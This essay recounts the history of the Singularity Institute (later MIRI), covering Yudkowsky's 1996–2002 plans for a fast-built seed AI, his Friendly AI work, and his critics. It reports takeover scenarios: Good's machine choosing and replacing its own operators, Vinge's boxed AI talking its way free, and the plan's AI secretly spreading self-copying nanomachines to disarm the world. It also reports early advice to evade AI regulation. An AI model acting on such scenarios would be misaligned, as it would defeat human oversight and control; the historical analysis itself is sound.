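# The Singularity Institute's turn from building AGI to warning about it

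## The institute, its people and the ideas it started from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), who funded it. The small American charity aimed to quickly create a machine smarter than any human. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that the machine he had planned would have killed everyone. The institute changed its work accordingly, took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and now campaigns for the world to stop developing AI.

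Yudkowsky and his colleagues feared AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That timing is why people still argue over what they believed and when, because some critics call fear of AI a story that AI companies tell to make their products look powerful.

Yudkowsky was 20 at the founding and had never attended college. An interviewer who spoke with him in 2008 later opened Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* by placing him among smart people with preposterous beliefs, along with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

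MIRI publishes its own history, and volunteers have compiled a longer one with references, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Put together, they give this outline:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Yudkowsky, aged 17, publishes the essay "Staring into the Singularity" |
| 2000 | He posts "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January; the institute opens in July |
| 2001 | The institute gains tax-exempt status and publishes "Creating Friendly AI" |
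| 2000–2003 | Yudkowsky changes his mind about what a superhuman AI would do |
| 2005 | The institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2006 | It holds the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI |
| 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI and turns from outreach to mathematics |
| 2020 | Its leaders lose confidence that their research will succeed in time |
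| 2023 | It shifts much of its effort to warning the public and politicians |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | MIRI still calls for a halt to AI development |

The two histories describe the founding aim differently. MIRI's staff now write that the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines quotes the charity's Form 990, its annual filing with the US tax authority, where the stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two aims are compatible, since someone can want to build a friendly AI quickly, but the official wording makes the founders look more careful than MIRI's current staff describe them.

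### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. A satnav can only plan routes, but an AGI could also fill in the driver's tax return and learn Polish. A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field, including surgery, law and persuasion. Early texts often use the word "transhuman" for it.

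*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) uses *Singularity* to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The word also implies that people cannot predict what happens after that point, much as a family dog can learn that a suitcase means a trip but cannot understand a mortgage or why the family is moving house. Other writers have since used the word for any rapid technological change, and Yudkowsky advises readers on his website to forget the word. He calls someone who works to bring about the Singularity a *Singularitarian*.

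His proposed route was a *seed AI*, which would start out less intelligent than a human, redesign itself to be a little more intelligent, use the gain to redesign itself again, and continue until it passed human ability. Toolmakers similarly use each new tool to make a better one, but a seed AI would be improving its own mind.

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term, from about 2000, for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In the institute's 2001 notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, published by the Foresight Institute, he described it as "goal architectures for benevolence". *Alignment* is now the usual name for the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. A cleaning robot told to leave no mess in sight is badly aligned if it hides the mess in a cupboard. MIRI dates the word to more than a decade after the institute took up the problem,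 so the early documents don't use it even where they discuss the same problem.

### The mailing lists

The idea of building such a machine on purpose grew up among transhumanists, people who want technology to take humanity beyond its present limits: longer lives, better memories, minds running on computers. Their best-known meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, counted hundreds of discussions there whose ideas later surfaced in the published work of Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. (The screen name belongs to Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director.)

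Yudkowsky described how he came to the idea of the Singularity in a post to the list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998). He had grown up wanting to explore the galaxy as an uploaded mind. Then, in a library book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, he read a sentence about history passing beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

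A few months after that library visit, on 18 November 1996, he announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians in a post titled *Sites* (1996). The essay offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Ten days later he sent the list a copy of a letter, *Nanotechnology* (1996), to someone *Fortune* had interviewed about molecular machines. It contains a six-line forecast whose arithmetic shows how people on the list could reason.

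Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing this 100,000-fold gap takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years at one doubling every eighteen months, so computers would match the brain around 2021. From then on, he assumed, computers would do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling would still take eighteen months, but the machines would then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next, then four and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to three years, after which computing power would in theory be infinite, which puts the Singularity at about 2025.

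He did not take the sum literally. In the same letter he called the arguments "totally implausible", because real growth runs into limits (bacteria in a dish never outweigh the world) and because bacteria, unlike the computers in his scenario, cannot think their way around those limits. The first step is probably the weaker one, since matching the brain's raw speed does not by itself produce a researcher, and the six lines contain no argument that it would.

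He soon ran mailing lists of his own. The Singularitarian list opened in March 1999. On New Year's Day 2000 he posted his full strategy, with a target date of 2010, to the Extropians as *SITE* (2000). SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", opened that February for discussing superintelligence and risks to human survival. The proposal for an institute therefore went first to a few mailing lists of enthusiasts rather than to a university or a company.

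### Warnings its members could already read

Worry about thinking machines is much older than these lists. Muehlhauser's timeline starts in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who expected machines to supplant people and wanted every machine destroyed. It goes on to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser, who headed Yudkowsky's institute, said he compiled the timeline partly because the history might reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

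The central argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

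In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book about AI, the filmmaker James Barrat complains that people who quote the passage usually leave out that condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction for beginners, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Barrat adds that readers also forget how the paper begins. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good was thus urging haste and naming the danger in the same paper, a position not far from Yudkowsky's in 2000.

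Good went further in 1970, when he answered the suggestion that people could keep a hand on the power switch. He argued that a clever machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Safety therefore had to depend on the machine's goals. He called for an association to study the matter and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. MIRI, founded thirty years after Good's call, describes itself as the first organisation to work on the problem as a technical one.

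In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept, and thinks the assistant was probably the only other person who knew of it, so it cannot have influenced anyone on the mailing lists.

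Vinge's essay certainly circulated there. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's passage, including its condition, but objected that Good had not followed the idea through, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed physical extinction as one possible outcome, and not necessarily the most frightening.

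Vinge considered two safeguards and rejected both. He argued that confining the machine would fail because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Building strict rules into it would make it less able than a rival without them, and competition would favour the rival. He rejected a ban for the same reason, since any country that passed one would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first. He thought people still had some freedom to set the starting conditions. Anyone who accepts all this has little reason to campaign against superintelligence and a strong reason to want the right people to build it. The institute began from roughly that position, but it now demands a halt and so rejects Vinge's claim that no halt could hold.

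In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had given another reason to build intelligent machines quickly. He granted that they threaten human existence, but argued that viruses and asteroids do too, and that a more capable civilisation stands a better chance against those. Yudkowsky's plan relied on a similar argument, that AI should be built before nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom, some of which might copy themselves without limit) became a danger.

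Three months after the plan appeared, Bill Joy presented the opposite conclusion to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer maker. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and large facilities, while these technologies might need little beyond knowledge. He judged defensive shields to be about as dangerous as the threats they would stop. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that verifying it would be far harder for technologies with commercial uses.

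Joy and Yudkowsky agreed that human extinction was a real possibility within their lifetimes. They disagreed about whether humanity could choose not to build a technology, which Joy thought it had already done once. He thought so few people spoke up because "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers."

### Two kinds of evidence

The evidence for what Yudkowsky believed, and when, comes from two kinds of text, and both have faults. The first is what he and others wrote between 1996 and 2003 (list posts, plans, web pages and tax returns). These texts are free of hindsight, but they are advocacy, written to win recruits and donors, and some changed after publication. The surviving online copy of *The Plan to Singularity* is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001. It opens with a note that much of it is obsolete because the institute no longer intended to work through an open-source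 industry, so it is not quite the document the Extropians saw on New Year's Day 2000. The record is also incomplete. Muehlhauser reported that the Extropians' early discussions were private by agreement among subscribers. When a reader pointed out posts from 1996 and 1997 in the public archive, he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong, but the list's first five years still seem to be closed. Nearly every early publication that Timelines lists is Yudkowsky's, and there is almost nothing from the Atkinses, who provided the money.

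The second sort is Yudkowsky's own account from 2008, in a series of LessWrong essays under the heading "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) looks back five years or more, and the titles in the series alone show that he is telling a story of error and growth. Such confessions are somewhat credible because they embarrass the person making them. But a convert's story also lends authority to the later belief, and by 2008 his institute depended on that belief.

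In his 1998 post about Vinge, Yudkowsky had already granted that superintelligences might take people apart for spare atoms, and had declared the Singularity worth pursuing anyway. The possibility of extinction was therefore not new to him when his thinking changed between 2000 and 2003. Someone who knew only the 2008 titles might not realize this, so it can help to check one kind of source against the other.

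Yudkowsky has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, still treats his early forecasts as a reason to doubt his current ones, arguing that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

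## The plan to build superintelligence as fast as possible, 1996–2000

The 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" opens with a shorter version of the forecast in Yudkowsky's letter about nanotechnology, in which computers take over the work of making computers faster. Laurel Papworth's short blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) quotes the opening as it stood then. In that version, Yudkowsky started from a doubling time of two years instead of the letter's eighteen months and again arrived at 2021. He added that personally he would like to do it sooner.

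When he announced the essay, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that it would show how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human being must be, and how futile it is to discuss life after the Singularity. He wanted to hurry towards the Singularity even though nobody could foresee its results, because he felt sure that the "Powers", his word for minds far beyond the human, would be ethical. By 1998 he found his first version of this belief suspiciously convenient, because he had taken it to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself.

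Yudkowsky had heard the opposite view within weeks of publishing the essay. A member of the list wrote that an IQ of 160 was enough to make most days with other people annoying, and wondered how an AI with an IQ of 1600 would keep from starting Armageddon just to end the annoyance. In *SI* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a post subtitled "Unimaginative extrapolations", he compared this fear to a description of Heaven whose walls are 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. He seems to have meant that the list member had taken a human irritation and multiplied it by ten. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to predictions that scale up human kindness.

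In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI", his first design for the AI. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it a 200K tome (roughly the length of a short book) and used it as the basis for a series of educated guesses about life after the Singularity, a subject he had called futile two years before. The design covered only the last stage, the seed AI. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, he saw that a programming language he had been sketching might lead by steps to that AI. He noted that he might be able to map the full path, and decided to write *The Plan to Singularity*. He worked out its technical steps backwards, from superintelligence to a programmer's first task.

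### The deadline

Yudkowsky began the plan by defining success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. A war with billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure. He named AI as the best candidate for bringing success about and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so he was already arguing for building superintelligence quickly as a way to prevent human extinction.

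He worried less about an accident in which self-copying machines run out of control ("grey goo") than about a war. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons at full speed, try to keep everyone else from getting them, and use their lead for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside these organisations tried to hack into the system or seize power. He noted that Cold War veterans say they do not know how the world avoided nuclear war for forty years. He thought the reason was that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack these limitations.

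He acknowledged that this was a sketch. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take, and he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. Yet he projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, and the rest of the plan follows from that projection. Nobody had built such weapons by 2010, and nobody has since.

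Yudkowsky gave his dates in "CRNS time" ("Current Rate No Singularity"), meaning the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the other technologies on his list came first. For nanotechnology he started from a 2015 estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, quoted in *Wired* in 1995. He gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with the midpoint at 2012, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040.

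On these figures, the war would come ten years before AI. He then considered how easily money and effort could speed up each technology. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to hurry, so he gave up on it as a way to win the race. AI was only ten years behind, and he thought it easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. He therefore set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable. He admitted that this schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

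The deadline affected even small details of the plan. If a company patented an algorithm that every mind needs, the war would come before the twenty-year US patent ran out. He proposed a software licence under which anyone who built on the project's code would lose the right to block it with patents.

He also planned for losing the race. The first priority would then be to put survival stations into space before the military applications arrived. He ranked the survival of the species above that of any individuals, himself included. His preferred strategy was to design a crude seed AI in advance, without running it, for the far faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Those computers might come soon after the first nanotechnology, so the wait for a superintelligence could be short. He thought Australia might survive if the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war instead.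 He wanted records of AI research kept where the survivors could find them, because they would face the same race again in ten or fifty years.

### From a programming language to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any one team with a realistic budget. He wanted to do what the founders of the Web had done, which was to design a small core and let the rest of the world fill it in. The core would be open source, meaning that anyone could read, use and improve the code. (He rejected venture capital for this reason among others.)

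The first piece of the plan was *Flare*, a new programming language. It would store the program, its data and eventually the state of the running program in XML, a format that labels every piece of text. Anyone could then attach a note to any part, for instance that a number is a price and can never be negative, and other programs could read the note. Flare was the easiest job on the list and the only one Yudkowsky felt he could delegate. He had half a megabyte of notes for it but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware".

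The second piece was *Aicore*, a general framework for reasoning, to which programmers would add a module for each subject. Each module had four jobs, which in chess would be to represent the board, notice that a bishop attacks a rook, understand how the attack serves a plan, and invent a move. The core would supply planning, prediction and learning, so somebody writing a module for cash flow would not have to program them again. The first Aicore could not learn a new subject by itself or alter its own design. Yudkowsky thought it would be enough in the early stages to match Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well in areas as different as game-playing and chip design.

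Yudkowsky meant to apply Aicore to programming first, so companies would improve it for their own reasons. He argued that humans have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code, so a programmer resembles a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. By his account, software and computers made up half of US capital spending, and a tool that cut the cost of development would spread fast. Each improvement a company paid for would also bring Aicore closer to understanding its own code. This part of the plan was clever because it did not need anyone outside a small circle to care about the Singularity.

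After some years, the two lines of development would merge in a *self-optimising compiler*. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. This one would also translate those instructions back into Flare. The AI could then read all of its own code in the computer's memory, rewrite it to run faster, and use the added speed to repeat the process.

Yudkowsky did not expect this loop to run all the way to superintelligence. He thought it would produce a highly optimised version of the same design, full of coding tricks but unable to do scientific research or discuss philosophy. To go further, the AI needed what he called a "fundamental spark of creativity". That would come from *Elisson*, the seed AI described in "Coding a Transhuman AI". Its makers would explain every level of its design in terms it could understand, from the lines of code to the reasoning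 behind the whole, and give it the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky described the ordinary software engineering in some detail, but left the question of how to produce the spark to future work by extremely able people.

He gave what he called wild guesses for the early stages: a first public release of Flare in six months to a year, an Aicore that "does something cool" in two to three years, and a substantial number of users in about four years. This left six years for the remaining stages.

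The last stage would be short. Once some version of Elisson showed enough progress, the institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer available, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected the AI to go from well below human intelligence to well above it without stopping, because near the human level a little more intelligence makes a much better programmer. As evidence he offered, probably at least half as a joke, the fact that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals.

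The AI would then take over the effort. Yudkowsky wanted a laboratory ready for it in the institute's basement, with a microscope that can move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that it would develop full nanotechnology there in a couple of days. Tiny machines would go out into the world and copy themselves in secret until, probably a few hours later, there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The 150,000 deaths a day around the world would cease. In this plan, one party would secretly develop self-copying machines and use them to disarm everyone else, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared except for who would control the machines.

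The plan included some precautions. Yudkowsky wanted the later versions of Aicore to have a goal system with nearly all the safeguards of a real AI, in case one of them took off unexpectedly. But he also counted "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature person accepts. He feared that once the AI was ready to run, the institute's board, made up of donors who had liked the sound of the Singularity, would lose its nerve or demand unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

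Yudkowsky's first answer to who should decide the AI's goals was "Well, me, of course." His considered answer was whoever knew the most about the AI. He did not want the board, a vote of Singularitarians, or a vote of the whole planet to decide, because he thought these were engineering questions that politics could only spoil. Staff contracts would let the engineers leave with the code. He was satisfied that somebody who intimately understood the AI was unlikely to "voluntarily do anything blatantly suicidal". He granted that engineers might still make mistakes, but judged that less bad than letting the question become political.

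### The formula for choosing between futures

An appendix to the plan has a formula for decisions of this sort. List the possible futures and give each one a value. For each action open to you, estimate how probable it makes each future. Then multiply each probability by the value of that future, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total:

value of action A = sum, over all futures F, of (probability of F given A) × (value of F)

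Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions. Action 1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with 50%. Action 2 leads to nanowar with 20% and to the Singularity with 45%. He supplied no values, and the answer depends on them. Suppose that the Singularity counts as 1 and futures with neither event as 0:

| Value of nanowar | Action 1 | Action 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
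| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Action 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | Neither |
| −1 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 | Action 2 |

Someone who only wants to maximize the chance of the Singularity should take action 1. Someone who thinks a nanowar would be as bad as the Singularity would be good should take action 2, which lowers the chance of the Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of a nanowar by ten. The chance that neither happens is 20% under action 1 and 35% under action 2, so anyone who values another few decades of ordinary life has a further reason to prefer action 2. Yudkowsky gave that reason little weight because he thought that life as we know it must end either in self-destruction or in better minds.

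He said that he had never done the arithmetic for a real choice, and that estimates to within a factor of ten were good enough. If small changes in the numbers changed the advice, he wrote, "navigation" (his name for the method) was the wrong tool. By that rule, his own example is inconclusive. The formula gave him a habit of asking how far an action shifts the probabilities. For instance, he considered people who would prefer a Singularity that began with uploaded humans because such minds might be nicer. Even if they were right, he argued, they should not sabotage AI research, because a fight between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

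The same reasoning shows how much the plan depended on the threat of nanowar. If humanity were certain to die in a nanowar unless somebody hurried, then hurrying would be the better choice even if a superintelligence built that way would kill everyone nine times out of ten. But if humanity had even one chance in five of surviving without hurrying, hurrying would halve its chances. Yudkowsky had written in 1998 that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the dark possibilities, including human extinction, stood at 0% or at 90%. In the plan he said that people could not afford to be picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity they got. Both statements follow if the alternative is near-certain death, and the evidence for that was the war he found hard to picture.

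### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

The formula gives every Singularity the same value, good or bad, so anyone using it needs a reason to expect a good one. Yudkowsky described his reason in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of his 2008 essays about his errors, on the site Read the Sequences. His parents used to tell him that experience counted for more than intelligence, especially when he questioned their religion. He concluded that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it. When somebody later objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, he took this as another failure to understand intelligence. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a puzzle about when to cooperate) to a chimpanzee, so a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral.

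The chimpanzee example shows that working out some moral questions takes intelligence, but not that whoever can work them out will care about the answer. A good swindler, for example, understands the Prisoner's Dilemma very well and still cheats people.

By 1997 he also had an argument that was supposed to hold even for people without this intuition. He set it out again, in order to reject it, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, also on Read the Sequences. It goes like this:

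1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. That case adds the same amount to every action and so drops out of the sum.
3. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we do not know what it is.
4. People have argued about the meaning for thousands of years without settling it, so we need a superintelligence to find it.
5. Someone may object that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, and then the objection fails, or nothing is right or wrong, and then there is no reason not to build it.

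The second step is mathematically sound. If all outcomes have equal value, they cannot favour any action, and as Yudkowsky later noticed, this also holds if they are all worth 100. The error is in the fifth step, which offers two possibilities and omits a third: human lives may matter, and a superintelligence may be perfectly able to work this out and kill everyone anyway. He had missed this case because he thought of "should" as a force that binds any mind that discovers it, so a machine that knew the right thing to do would have to do it. The fifth step depends on that view.

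He found a second fault in how the argument had affected his work. Because he thought he had proved that the meaningless case could be ignored, he never felt obliged to define "meaning" or "intelligence" exactly. He knew the objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, but he put it on a list of problems too hard for humans, along with consciousness and the existence of the universe, and left all three for the superintelligence to solve. Its builders would therefore create it while admitting that they did not know what morality was.

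Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences is a later reconstruction, and he warns in it that he does not trust his memory and cannot bear to reread his old writings. But those writings support his account. In the 1998 post he went through the same alternatives (life has meaning or it does not, we will become Powers or we will die) and concluded that the Singularity was right in every case. If humanity died giving birth to something greater, he asked, was that so horrible? In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors". By then he still assumed that a superintelligence would be ethical, but he no longer assumed that an ethical superintelligence would spare people.

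### Against slowing anybody down

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which went with the plan, bears the same date, 1 January 2000, but the surviving text includes revisions up to April 2001, when the institute was already at work. It lists four principles that define a Singularitarian and five that describe most Singularitarians. One of the defining four requires a Singularitarian to accept the same fate as everyone else. People who believe that the Singularity will exterminate humanity can still be Singularitarians, as long as they believe that it will exterminate them too.

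He returned to this possibility under the heading "Solidarity". Even if somebody knew that any superintelligence would kill everyone, he wrote, this "Shiva-Singularity" (Shiva is the Hindu god of destruction) might still be a goal for all humanity to share. He found it much less attractive than the paradise he hoped for, but dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. In the argument about the race, AI is worth building because it might save people, but here it would be worth building even if it were certain to kill everyone, because the new mind would be better than the ones it replaced.

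Yudkowsky gave two other reasons for speed that did not depend on nanotechnology. The first was that delay would leave many people then living to die of old age, and he wanted to keep his four grandparents, who were all still alive. The second was that delay could only be temporary. Sooner or later somebody would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he preferred the superintelligence because an intelligence "can have conscience". He argued that if a species could stay at the human level forever, an older one would have done so and filled the universe, yet the sky is empty. But he also admitted that he could think of no future for an intelligent species, including a successful Singularity, that would explain the empty sky. The observation therefore does not favor his choice over any other.

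Yudkowsky asked why, if nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a planetwide war, people shouldn't try to delay it. By his own dates, delaying it ten years would have done as much to let AI arrive first as building AI ten years sooner. Part of his answer, under the heading "Nonsuppression", was that a ban in the democracies would leave the development to rogue states or terrorists. He supported efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but thought that refusing to develop them would have been suicide, since Hitler or Stalin might then have had them alone.

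He also argued that for every transhumanist who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably one with the opposite view. If each tried to ban what the other was building, both technologies would be left to people with less foresight. He thought a law against one technology would lead to laws against the rest. Finally, he said he could not presume to know better than the people developing the dangerous technologies, since for all he knew, AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide.

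The practical point is the strongest of these and is close to Vinge's argument against bans, but it treats a ban as all or nothing. A partial ban that slowed the leading laboratories by a few years might have been worth having for someone whose whole problem was a ten-year gap. Joy's example of biological weapons also counts against the practical point, but it appeared only after the plan.

Yudkowsky thought Singularitarians should oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and evade the regulations if they passed. He thought the United States was unlikely to impose a complete ban, the kind MIRI now asks governments for, unless the Singularity became a major public issue. But he could imagine laws troublesome enough to force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He wanted copies of all the work kept in several offshore locations. If things got worse, the programmers should be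 ready to go underground, work anonymously and submit encrypted code.

He had already changed the design to attract less attention. In an earlier version, the final program ran across the Internet on thousands of ordinary computers, but he dropped this mainly because it gave regulators and protesters too tempting a target. He wrote that the best outcome would include no interference from politicians and no fad television programmes about the Singularity. He expected somebody to spread the idea anyway, so he drew up rules for introducing it gradually, with mild articles for newcomers leading to web pages with the full account. Authors could leave things out of the first articles, but they must not write anything they did not believe, or anything that would feel like a lie to a reader who went on to the full account.

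## Founding the institute and trying to build a Friendly AI, 2000–2002

The institute opened on 27 July 2000. On 1 September, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky marked as obsolete large parts of *The Plan to Singularity*, the route he had laid out on New Year's Day. He explained that the institute now existed and that a second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his seed AI design, had changed his strategy. He had planned for an open-source industry whose companies would improve a reasoning program for their own profit until it could become a mind. Now a private team would write the seed AI directly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the institute aimed to deliberately create a self-improving AI that could pass human level, and that he expected to lead the research once coding began.

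In the plan, he had thought a mind was too complex for any one team to build on a realistic budget. The new strategy therefore depended far more on his design being right.

The institute kept Flare, the programming language that was to start the industry, as a tool. It began accepting tax-exempt donations on 8 April 2001, and on 23 July it announced that work on Flare had formally started under Dmitriy Myshkin. Two weeks later, in *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2001) called Flare necessary but added that the AI "doesn't take its shape from Flare". The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. It is the only software project that Timelines lists for these years, and the seed AI never got beyond written plans. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers".

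### "Call me when you have running code"

Outsiders soon noticed the lack of code. On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, and the Foresight Institute's news site invited comments on it. The next day *Wired* published Declan McCullagh's report "Making HAL Your Pal", whose title refers to the computer that kills crew members in the film *2001*. The report opened with Yudkowsky's "undeniably unusual pursuit" and said the institute claimed to have the answers for the next stage of human evolution.

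Yudkowsky liked the article's title and summary, but thought the rest had too much about his life and nothing that would show a cognitive scientist an idea worth following up. McCullagh published his reply, and Eugene Leitl (2001) forwarded it to the Extropians list under the title *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*. Yudkowsky wrote that even one sentence would have helped, such as "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". He also asked, "How the devil do they think code gets written?" The institute had no code, he wrote, said so everywhere, and was begging for the money to write some.

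Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was plainly a real person but the project was not for real, and he sided with an anonymous critic who had said "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Adrian Tymes (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, a post in the same discussion, agreed and complained that he had once offered to program part of the plan, but Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were in order.

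Yudkowsky (2001) replied to Tymes within half an hour that the institute's one full-time worker was busy with Friendly AI, so Flare could not start until somebody else could run it. He had also just lost his best chance to test his Friendly AI work. Ben Goertzel, whose company was building an AI called Webmind, had asked him how to make it Friendly. Yudkowsky put aside his other work and wrote a paper with diagrams in about a week, but Webmind then went out of business.

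The critics were right that nobody could judge a design for a mind without running some of it. Their objection is weaker against the safety work, which Yudkowsky did first because he thought the running code might be dangerous.

### The seed AI on paper

Yudkowsky set out the design in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001) and reworked it in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he announced as a draft in April 2002. He described a mind as five levels, each built from the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality handles one kind of experience, as the visual cortex handles sight. Programmers would write only the code for the modalities. The AI would form concepts from its experience, combine concepts into thoughts, and solve problems by stringing thoughts together. He contrasted this with older AI, in which a programmer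 might type in the fact that cats chase mice and the program would manipulate the word "cat" without any experience of cats.

The design was deliberately messy. Yudkowsky's "Law of Pragmatism" held that any kind of thinking people can express mathematically or prove correct is too simple to add much to intelligence, but twelve years later his institute turned to mathematical research.

His August 2001 post described the first steps. Once the parts worked separately, they would have to produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would choose the thought in advance and debug the general machinery until it produced that thought, without writing special code to fake it. Work would then divide into three tracks, for symbols, thoughts and deliberation.

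On the symbol track, programmers first hand-code a symbol for "three billiard balls", which lets the AI recognise three balls, recall an example and apply the idea. They extend it to "three sets of four billiard balls" and then write a symbol for "number". Next they delete "three" and test whether the AI can form the idea again, first with their guidance and then in a simulated world where the idea is useful. Yudkowsky expected the last step, in which the AI arrives at "number" unaided, to be extremely difficult.

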